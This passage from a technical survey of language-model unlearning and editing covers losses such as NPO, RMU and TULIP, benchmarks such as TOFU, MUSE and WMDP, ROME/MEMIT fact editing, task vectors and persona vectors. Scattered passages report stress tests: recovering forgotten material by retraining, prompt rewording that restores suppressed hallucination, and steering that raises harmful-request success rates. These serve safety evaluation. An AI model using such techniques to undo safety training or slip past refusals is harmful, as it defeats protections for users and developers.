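$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retained data. *SoK* also describes a variant whose second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on retained texts have moved from those of the original model. This variant preserves the original model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

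A retain term slows the damage but does not remove its cause, because the first term can still decrease without limit. In the two-author test, gradient difference also peaked at the sixth step and then declined. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, had the same model forget ten authors. Its score for general ability fell from 0.62 to 0.56 with gradient difference and to 0 with ascent alone.

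### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues wanted a forgetting loss that would weaken by itself. They started from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Their version, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats every answer in the forget set as rejected and uses no preferred answers. Let $r$ be the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is

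$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. It approaches zero as $r$ does and can't go lower. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ this weight develops as follows, while ascent keeps a weight of 1 throughout:

| Answer's probability relative to the original model ($r$) | NPO weight |
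|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1/60 | 0.80 |
| $e^{-20}$ | 0.24 |
| $e^{-50}$ | 0.013 |

Such tiny values of $r$ are less extreme than they look, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 20-token answer, $r$ falls to $e^{-20}$ when each token becomes about 2.7 times less probable. If the probability of the single token "Lisbon" falls from 0.6 to 0.01, $r$ is $1/60$, so NPO's updates are still at 80% of full strength. A smaller $\beta$ delays the weakening of these updates further, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

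In the logistic regression setting, the weights drift under NPO only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Taking ten times as many steps moves the weights ten times as far under gradient ascent, but eventually adds only a fixed distance under NPO. The drift never stops, so NPO delays the collapse but doesn't rule it out. The slower drift also has a drawback, as *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that NPO removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does.

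### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues traced two weaknesses of NPO to its comparison with the original model. At the start, the ratio $r$ equals 1 for every answer, so NPO begins exactly like ascent and does much of its damage to general ability in the first passes over the data. The ratio also doesn't reflect how well the original model had learned each answer. A memorised answer and a barely learned one get the same weight once their probabilities have fallen by the same proportion, although the model may still produce the memorised one easily. NPO matched the never-taught model least closely on the answers that the original model had memorised best.

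SimNPO drops the original model and looks at the answer's current probability, adjusted for its length of $|y|$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right].$$

This multiplies the ascent gradient by

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}.$$

The factor $1/|y|$ stops long answers from dominating. A 20-token answer contributes four times as many token gradients as a 5-token answer, but SimNPO divides their sum by a number four times as large. Fan and colleagues had found that NPO did worse on the shorter half of the answers than on the longer half.

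### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the hidden states instead of the output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove knowledge useful for building weapons. One version of their paper calls it CUT. The engineer picks a layer, a random direction $u$ of length 1 and a scale $c$. If $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the hidden states at that layer on forget-set text, each with $d$ numbers, the forgetting loss is

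$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\lVert z_j - c\,u\right\rVert^2.$$

A retain term penalises the squared distance between the new and original hidden states on other text. When the forgetting loss is small, the later layers receive almost the same hidden states for any forget text, so they get little information about its content. The forgetting loss reaches its minimum of zero when every hidden state on the forget text equals $c\,u$, and its gradient shrinks as the states approach that value. RMU therefore has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent.

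That end point removes more than the targeted fact. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then used RMU to try to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. Accuracy on the occupations fell close to random guessing, as intended, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%. Tuning the layer and the other settings did not eliminate this loss. A company that used RMU to remove Amsel's birthplace from a model could easily remove her profession as well.

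Researchers disagree about which of these methods aim to remove knowledge and which suppress it. *SoK* classifies RMU as suppression and both ascent and NPO as attempts at removal. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite. They say that losses on the output can change a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge, while methods like RMU at least target the knowledge itself. Only tests that try to recover the forgotten answers can show whether a given run removed the knowledge or suppressed it.

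None of the five losses contains information about how the never-taught model would answer. The first four keep falling as the probability of "Lisbon" goes to zero, even after it drops below the probability the never-taught model would give. RMU pushes hidden states toward a random point where the never-taught model's hidden states would not normally be. The right amount of forgetting is reached at some point during training, but the loss can't be used to identify that point.

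### TOFU and the never-taught model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test in which researchers can feasibly train the never-taught model. It consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors. Because the authors do not exist, a language model cannot have read about them before fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on all 200 authors and another, the never-taught model, on only the authors to be kept. They then make the first copy unlearn the remaining 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and compare it with the second.

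The comparison uses a truth ratio for each question, which is the ratio of the probability of false answers to the probability of a reworded true one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' distributions of this ratio by finding the largest difference in the share of questions that fall below any given value. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

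Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap. If the largest gap is always 0.2, forget quality is about 0.4 on the 40 questions of the 1% split, which passes easily. It falls to about 0.0007 on the 200 questions of the 5% split and about 0.0000002 on the 400 questions of the 10% split. Scores from different splits are therefore not comparable, and a method may seem to fail on larger forget sets only because the test is stricter. A low score can mean either that the model forgot too little or that it forgot too much.

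Forget quality doesn't measure what the model writes. Kim and colleagues asked unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to name a geology author born in Karachi. The correct answer in TOFU is Hina Ameen. The never-taught model made up another name, Anaya Jehangir. The unlearned model answered "HinaAmeen" after NPO and "Hinaameer Ameen" after gradient difference, and it gave the correct name after SimNPO or RMU. NPO's average forget quality in that experiment was 0.24, well above the threshold.

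The second TOFU score, model utility, summarises performance on the retained authors, on real authors and on facts about the world. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that some methods scored above the original model because their retain term trains on retained answers that also appear in the utility test. Scores also depend on how a paper defines utility. Fan and colleagues combined several kinds of measurement and gave the original model 0.62, while Kim and colleagues used only word overlap, which puts an untouched model at about 0.94.

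In 2024, Maini and colleagues found that no existing method unlearned effectively on TOFU. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass on the 10% split, and that with a heavier retain term it could pass even when the model had to forget 90% of the authors. A moderate retain term improved both forget quality and utility, probably because it preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts. On the 5% split, Fan and colleagues, also in 2024, measured a forget quality of a few billionths for gradient ascent and gradient difference, 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO. Utility was 0.57 for NPO and 0.58 for SimNPO.

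Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the point in training where each reached its highest forget quality. Finding that point requires a model that was never taught the material to be forgotten, and anyone who already has that model can use it instead of unlearning.

### MUSE and WMDP

MUSE tests whether a model can forget real text, using Harry Potter books in one half and BBC news articles in the other. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes its main scores. VerbMem measures how closely the model reproduces the forgotten text, KnowMem how well it answers questions about that text, and UtilPres how well it answers questions about retained text. All three use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct passage or answer. A fourth score, PrivLeak, measures whether someone can still detect that the forgotten texts were in the training data.

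The target for VerbMem and KnowMem is the score of a model never trained on the news articles, which is above zero because some wording and some answers are predictable. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, a Llama-2-7B trained without the articles scored 20.8 on VerbMem and 33.3 on KnowMem. Gradient ascent reduced both scores to 0, but it also reduced the score on the retained questions to 0. After NPO, the model had stopped reciting the articles but could still report most of what they said. Its VerbMem score fell from 58.3 to 2.5, far below that of the model trained without the articles, while its KnowMem score fell only from 62.9 to 56.9.

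PrivLeak detects such overshooting. Its ideal score is 0, which a model never trained on the articles gets by definition. The original model scored −98.7 and the NPO model 108.9. Unlearning had changed the articles from unusually familiar to the model to unusually unfamiliar, and either extreme reveals that they were in the training data. Another weakness of word overlap is that a model can paraphrase a passage it was supposed to forget and still score as if it had forgotten it.

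WMDP covers dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues had experts write 4,157 four-choice questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Later papers use a slightly smaller set, which *Distinguishable Deletion* puts at roughly 3,670. The questions test knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the dangerous material, so that publishing them doesn't give readers instructions. Unlearning should lower accuracy towards the 25% expected from random guessing, without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

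The test is harder than it looks because the model unlearns from documents and then answers questions that other people wrote. But a model that always picks the same letter also scores about 25%, so a score near that level could reflect either missing knowledge or a broken ability to answer. There is also no comparison model that never read the dangerous material. Such a model, if it knew ordinary biology, would probably beat 25% by ruling out implausible options, so chance may be too low a target. Li and colleagues take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but they do not take a high score to mean that it is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

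### New methods in 2026

Kim and colleagues looked for the layer at which a model's answer is determined. They took hidden states from a Llama-3.1-8B trained on all the TOFU authors and inserted them, one at a time, into a copy that had not been trained on ten of those authors. Without an inserted state, the copy predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about those ten, mostly from the usual wording of such sentences. With one, it could predict all of them. The answer was therefore already complete in a middle layer, and even a model never trained on it could decode it from there. The layer at which this happened varied widely from token to token.

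Their method, TULIP, estimates that layer for each token by applying the model's output step to its intermediate hidden states. It then trains the hidden state there to be at right angles to the forgotten token's vector. The table gives forget quality on TOFU for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs. The LUNAR method steers hidden states towards those that produce refusals.

| Method | 1% of authors | 5% | 10% | Utility after 10% |
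|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The growing number of questions explains part of the decline from left to right, but not TULIP's lead within each column. That lead is smaller than it appears, because on 200 questions a p-value of 0.24 corresponds to a largest gap of about 0.10, and one of 0.89 to a gap of about 0.06. Some of the averages are also unstable. LUNAR's 0.54, for example, varied by 0.41 between runs. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, LUNAR beat TULIP by 0.37 to 0.16 on the 10% split.

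For the WMDP tests, Kim and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta, another open model. TULIP lowered its cybersecurity accuracy from 42.7% to 26.7% and barely lowered its MMLU score. Biology was harder to unlearn. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, still well above chance, and the MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 52.8%.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) gives the forgetting loss a stopping rule for each token. The rule uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training raises the entropy on forget-set text, and once it reaches a set fraction of the maximum, the gradient for that token is zero. Before each forgetting step, a few steps of ordinary training repair damage to the model's performance on the retained data. All changes stay in a small adapter, so an engineer can switch them off. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues replaced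 the stopping rule with gradient ascent on MUSE Books, the model lost nearly all its retained knowledge. When they replaced it with NPO, the model still reproduced the books almost perfectly.

On TOFU's 5% split with Llama-3.2-1B, BLADE preserved utility, scoring 0.597 compared with 0.599 for a model never taught the answers to be forgotten. It reduced word overlap with those answers to 0.054 and their probability to 0.015, well below the never-taught model's 0.383 and 0.127. The paper's composite score rewards lower values without limit, so it rates BLADE at 0.800 and the never-taught model at 0.676. This is a mistake in a measure of unlearning, because the never-taught model is the target. The result may still be good for an operator who only wants certain answers gone.

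The better evidence for BLADE comes from larger and repeated requests. On MUSE News, its closest competitor, PDU, scored higher on a single request (0.577 versus 0.544). But PDU's score fell to 0.005 when the forget set grew fourfold, and to 0.02 after two successive requests. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.56 as the forget set grew fourfold and through four successive requests. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues concede that BLADE is vulnerable when someone retrains the model on the forgotten data.

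Shkabrii and colleagues based their method, PINT, on statistical independence. A model can reproduce a forgotten text only if its hidden state at each position carries information about the next token. PINT measures this with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, computed over $m$ positions in the forget set:

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH).$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between the hidden states at positions $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the same token follows both positions and 0 otherwise. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages. The result is large when positions with similar hidden states tend to have the same next token, and close to zero when there is no such relation. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that this number, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model, limits how many more forgotten tokens the model can predict than it would by guessing.

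RMU also produces independence, by making all hidden states alike. PINT allows them to differ, so a model can still give two people two different made-up occupations. In the experiment where RMU severely reduced accuracy on university majors, PINT lowered accuracy on occupations to near chance and kept accuracy on majors at 97%. On Llama-3-70B, a much larger model than the others, PINT lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%.

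### How much depends on tuning

Each of these methods did best overall in tests by the researchers who proposed it, and the older methods' scores vary widely between papers. SimNPO scored 0.99 on TOFU's 5% split in 2024 and 0.04 in the tests by Kim and colleagues, who used a newer Llama model. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested SimNPO, the model hardly forgot anything and still gave the answers it was meant to forget a probability of 0.85. Yet when Yang and colleagues tuned both SimNPO and NPO on the 10% split, SimNPO did better on all six models they tried.

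Every method has settings such as $\lambda$, $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps, and papers usually report one combination per method. Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 combinations across seven methods and eight tests, using some 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. For each method, they plotted the best utility it achieved at every level of forgetting and computed the area under the curve, which is 1 if the method reaches the target without losing utility. PINT averaged 0.95 and the best older method 0.90. This is the fairest of the 2026 comparisons, and it suggests that much of the gap reported elsewhere is due to tuning. PINT's clearest advantage was in a test with random noise planted in the training data, where it made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

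Tuning did not remove the trade-off on MUSE News. Every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the never-taught model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest this is because the forget and retain sets, both BBC news, are too similar. Their similarity is 0.96 out of 1 by a standard measure of shared vocabulary, compared with 0.39 for the Harry Potter half of MUSE. Real removal requests often have the same problem, because the articles a publisher wants removed resemble the ones it leaves in.

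Yang and colleagues explain that good settings are hard to find because the training loss moved steadily in one direction while the test scores first improved and then got worse. An engineer who watches the loss therefore cannot tell when to stop. Even after they tuned each method over seven full runs on TOFU's 10% split, an AI judge rated the quality of one model's answers about the forgotten authors at 0.4, down from 6.1 before unlearning. That model was a Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with gradient difference.

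The paper proposes replacing most of the tuning with averaging. An engineer makes two unlearned models, mixes their weights with those of the original, and searches for the best proportions. Testing a mixture takes seconds or minutes and requires no further training. For NPO on the 8B model, averaging reduced the computation from 8.4 to 2.5 GPU-hours and slightly raised the overall score. For gradient difference, the judge's rating rose only to 2.1. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B-beta, tuned gradient difference lowered accuracy to 27.0% but also cut MMLU from 58.5% to 44.4%. With averaging, WMDP accuracy was 26.0% and MMLU was 49.3%.

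Averaging and tuning both need a score for comparing settings. Yang and colleagues scored each mixture by how much of the forgotten and retained answers someone could extract from it. This requires test questions for both sets of answers. TOFU supplies these questions, but a real removal request doesn't include them. Yang and colleagues also found that settings that worked on one model or dataset often failed on another. An engineer handling Ruth Amsel's request therefore can't just copy settings from a published experiment, and has no model trained without the forgotten data to compare with the result.

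## Editing single facts and subtracting learned behaviours

In fine-tuning, the training loss determines which weights change. Two other approaches calculate the change more directly. Knowledge editing solves for a small change to one or a few weight matrices that makes the model give a new answer about a subject. Task arithmetic trains an unwanted behaviour into a copy of the model, measures how the weights moved, and moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

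### Where a model looks up a fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which copies information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated which of these parts recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with random noise on the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single hidden states to their noise-free values. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs.

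They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to where it is used. Recall draws on several layers, so this does not give a fact a single location in the weights, and editing one layer can leave traces of the old answer.

### A rank-one edit

Rank-one model editing (ROME), from the same paper, changes one matrix $W$ in the feed-forward part of a middle layer. It treats $W$ as a store that maps keys to values. A key is an input vector that identifies the subject, and its value is an output vector that carries the subject's properties.

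To change Ruth Amsel's birthplace, an engineer first runs the model on some 50 short random texts, each followed by her name, and averages the inputs to $W$ at the name's last token. This average is her key $k_*$. The engineer then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model continue "Ruth Amsel was born in the city of" with "Oslo". A second term in the search keeps the predictions after "Ruth Amsel is a" close to the original ones, so that she does not turn into someone else. The weights change only in the last step:

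$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys already in the store, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The edited matrix changes the existing values least, measured by squared error, of all the matrices that map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. The change has rank one because it is a single column times a single row.

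In a two-dimensional example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key maps to itself. The new fact has the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(3, 1)$. Then $\Lambda = (3,1) - (1,0) = (2,1)$, and

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(0, 1)$ still maps to $(0, 1)$, but the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which used to map to itself, now maps to $(2.4, 1.4)$. It points largely in the same direction as the edited key, so its value moves by 80% of the full change. If this key belonged to another woman called Amsel, the model might now place her in Oslo too.

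The matrix $C$ reduces such spillover for keys that occur often. Suppose the store also held nine copies of $(0.8, 0.6)$. The same formula would then move that key's value by only 19% of the full change, but it would move the value for the rarer key $(0, 1)$ by 102% of the full change in the opposite direction. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and much more room, but an edit still affects the values of some other keys.

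### How researchers test an edit

Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They chose falsehoods because earlier tests often used new answers that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look too easy. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. The test repeats this comparison on reworded prompts to check whether the edit depends on one phrasing. It also checks neighbours, which are similar subjects for which the old answer is correct and should stay.

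With one edit at a time, ROME succeeded on 100% of the statements in GPT-2 XL and on 96.4% of the paraphrases. The model got 75.4% of the neighbours right, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also succeeded on every statement but reduced the neighbour score to 40.4%. This damage barely showed on an older test, zsRE, which uses one randomly chosen unrelated fact instead of neighbours. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was 24.2% before editing, 24.2% after ROME and 23.2% after fine-tuning.

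Free-form text from the edited model reveals effects that these scores miss. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. But it also said that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false. If a company corrects Amsel's birthplace, its model could also generate false details about a Norwegian childhood.

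A harder test is whether the model also answers correctly about facts that the edit implies. If Amsel was born in Oslo, she was born in Norway, and she is a possible answer to a question about people from Oslo. ROME fails on questions that run in reverse, from the city to the person. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. This is because the edit acts on inputs that resemble the subject's key, and a prompt that starts from the city never produces that key. A question about Amsel's country does produce it, but the search for $v_*$ optimized only for the word "Oslo" after a prompt about her city, so the model may not answer "Norway". An edit can therefore score perfectly on success and paraphrases while the model still contradicts it elsewhere.

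### Many edits at once, or one after another

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their version, MEMIT, puts the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and the new values in $M_1$, and solves for one joint change:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1.$$

$R$ is the gap between the new values and what the layer currently produces. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly old associations count against new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME imposes the new value as an exact constraint, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. In the two-dimensional example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the value of $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 0.5)$, halfway to the target.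 MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers (six in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J), editing them in order and recomputing the remaining gap after each one.

The table shows CounterFact scores for GPT-J, in per cent, after 10,000 edits:

| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
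| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Each score compares two answers, so ROME's results are at chance level. ROME still worked well after 10 edits but was deteriorating by 32. On a separate set of 10,000 true facts, ROME reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 27.0% to 0.9%, while MEMIT left it at 26.6%. Fine-tuning scored reasonably well in the table, but it made the model's free text so repetitive that Meng and colleagues call it a complete generation failure. MEMIT was the best of these methods by a wide margin, although the model still lost about one neighbouring fact in ten.

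Edits made in sequence interfere with one another, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose someone notices that the first edit wrongly changed the value of the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and uses ROME again to restore it. The second edit succeeds, but the first key now maps to $(1.72, 0.36)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, which undoes 64% of the original correction. The second edit also changes the value of $(0, 1)$, which the first edit had not changed. The estimate of $C$ comes from ordinary text and contains no record of earlier edits, so the formula does not specifically protect them. Solving for both keys together would satisfy both requests.

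MEMIT loses much of its advantage when an operator edits one fact at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with facts drawn from a random sample of 2,000. The neighbour score fell continuously with both MEMIT and ROME, though the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME. Every new ROME edit succeeded until the model abruptly broke down, so an operator who checked only the latest edit would have had no warning.

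Users of a deployed system report errors as they find them, so corrections arrive one after another. An operator who keeps the original weights can add each new correction to a list and reapply the whole list to them. For 10,000 facts, this took Meng and colleagues 7.4 hours with unoptimised code. The alternative is to store corrections outside the model and leave its weights unchanged.

### Subtracting a behaviour

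Rudeness or toxicity has no single subject whose key an engineer could look up. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, start instead from examples of the behaviour. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, which makes the behaviour worse, and record the difference in weights as a task vector $\tau$. They then subtract a multiple of it from the original weights:

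$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau.$$

Engineers choose the multiple $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out data. Like gradient ascent, subtraction pushes the model away from certain texts, but it gets its direction from ordinary training. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task vector method converges and concludes that it is less prone to excessive forgetting than ascent. An engineer can also apply the method to a forget set by fine-tuning on the unwanted records and subtracting the resulting change in weights. The same paper warns that the damage accumulates when an operator repeats this for successive requests.

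Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. In an image model, subtraction reduced average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

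The method worked much less well on a larger language model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) subtracted a toxic task vector from Llama-2-7B. The model's toxicity score on the ToxiGen benchmark fell only from 79.1 to 73.1, and its average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 35.9% to 31.5%. Their explanation is that fine-tuning on toxic text also strengthens abilities that any text teaches, such as grammar, and that subtraction removes these too.

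They therefore compared the toxic vector with those of seven models that other people had fine-tuned on unrelated material, including physics books and Roman novels. For each weight matrix, they found the directions that all the vectors shared, within a tolerance. They removed these directions from the toxic vector and subtracted only the remainder. This lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1 and kept average accuracy above 34%. The result depends on the comparison models, and using fewer of them reduced accuracy more.

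*Personality Vector* (2025) describes the same problem with personality traits. Subtracting a trait's vector lowered the model's score for that trait on a personality questionnaire, but the model also began to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. The paper interprets this as a loss of general conversational ability. A lower trait score may therefore mean only that the model has stopped answering like a person.

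### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in the hidden states, whereas a task vector is a direction in the weights. *LLM Persona Unlearning* credits a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues with the technique. An engineer instructs a model to answer questions with a trait such as sycophancy, and then instructs it to answer without the trait. In the notation of *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the vector at one layer is the difference between two averages:

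$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}^+}h(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}^-}h(x).$$

$\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$ contain the answers with and without the trait, respectively, and $h(x)$ is the hidden state averaged over the tokens of answer $x$. Subtracting a multiple of $v$ from the hidden state while the model generates text weakens the trait but leaves the weights unchanged, so this is a form of suppression.

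Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, turned persona vectors into permanent weight changes. As in ROME, their edit is a column times a row. The column is the persona vector, and the row responds to the layer's typical input instead of one subject's key, so subtracting the edit pushes most outputs away from the trait. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with prompts designed to provoke each trait. In the table, an AI judge scores each trait from 0 to 100. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after subtracting all three traits together.

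| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | GSM8K, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.1 |
| Persona vector during use | 58.7 | 79.1 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| Task vector | 8.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Rank-one edit | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.6 | 79.2 |

The comparison probably understates what the other methods can do, because Perin and colleagues chose each method's settings for strengthening a trait and then reversed the sign to subtract it. The rank-one edit also had side effects. Subtracting hallucination alone lowered the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2, a change that may be welcome but was not intended. On Qwen-2.5-7B, another open model, subtracting all three traits reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 69.6%.

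*LLM Persona Unlearning* uses the persona vector as a training target. Its method, PACE, fine-tunes the weights until a prompt for the trait moves the hidden state no further along $v$ than a matched prompt for good behaviour. A second loss aligns the rest of the hidden state with the one from the good prompt, so that the model still writes sensible responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, a score for the absence of hallucination rose from 13.1 to 93.6 out of 100, while average performance on four general tests fell from 68.7 to 63.9. Another AI model could still bring back some of the hallucination by rewording the prompts. With five attempts at each prompt, it lowered the score from 90.5 to 70.5 on a smaller set of questions. Impoliteness stayed fully suppressed under the same attack.

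Persona vectors can also keep a trait from entering the weights. In preventative steering, an engineer adds the vector to the hidden states while fine-tuning on data that would teach the trait, then removes it after training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less towards producing it. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the trained models expressed the trait at 89 to 100%. The strongest steering lowered sycophancy to 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B but left hallucination at 94.6%.

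Steering changed refusals of dangerous requests much more than it changed MMLU accuracy, which varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering grew stronger. Judged by MMLU alone, the steering would have seemed harmless. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because it counteracted damage that the hallucination data had done to the model's refusals. Steering against sycophancy raised this success rate from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. It left the rate unchanged in Qwen2.5-14B, but that model's compliance with unsafe prompts on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

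## Training models so that knowledge can be separated and removed

Fine-tuning and editing need little compute because they leave most of the network unchanged, but this also makes their effects easy to reverse. Shankar and colleagues reviewed such methods up to mid-2026 and found none that produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. Someone who has the model's weights can often restore the forgotten material by briefly training it on related text. To prevent this, a developer can rebuild the network after unlearning, confine the unwanted knowledge to weights that are later deleted, or keep the material out of the training data. All three approaches require access to large-scale training.

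### Identical answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether imitating the never-taught model's outputs almost perfectly would be enough to remove the knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. The model was small enough that they could also train a never-taught model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities in both languages almost matched those of the never-taught model.

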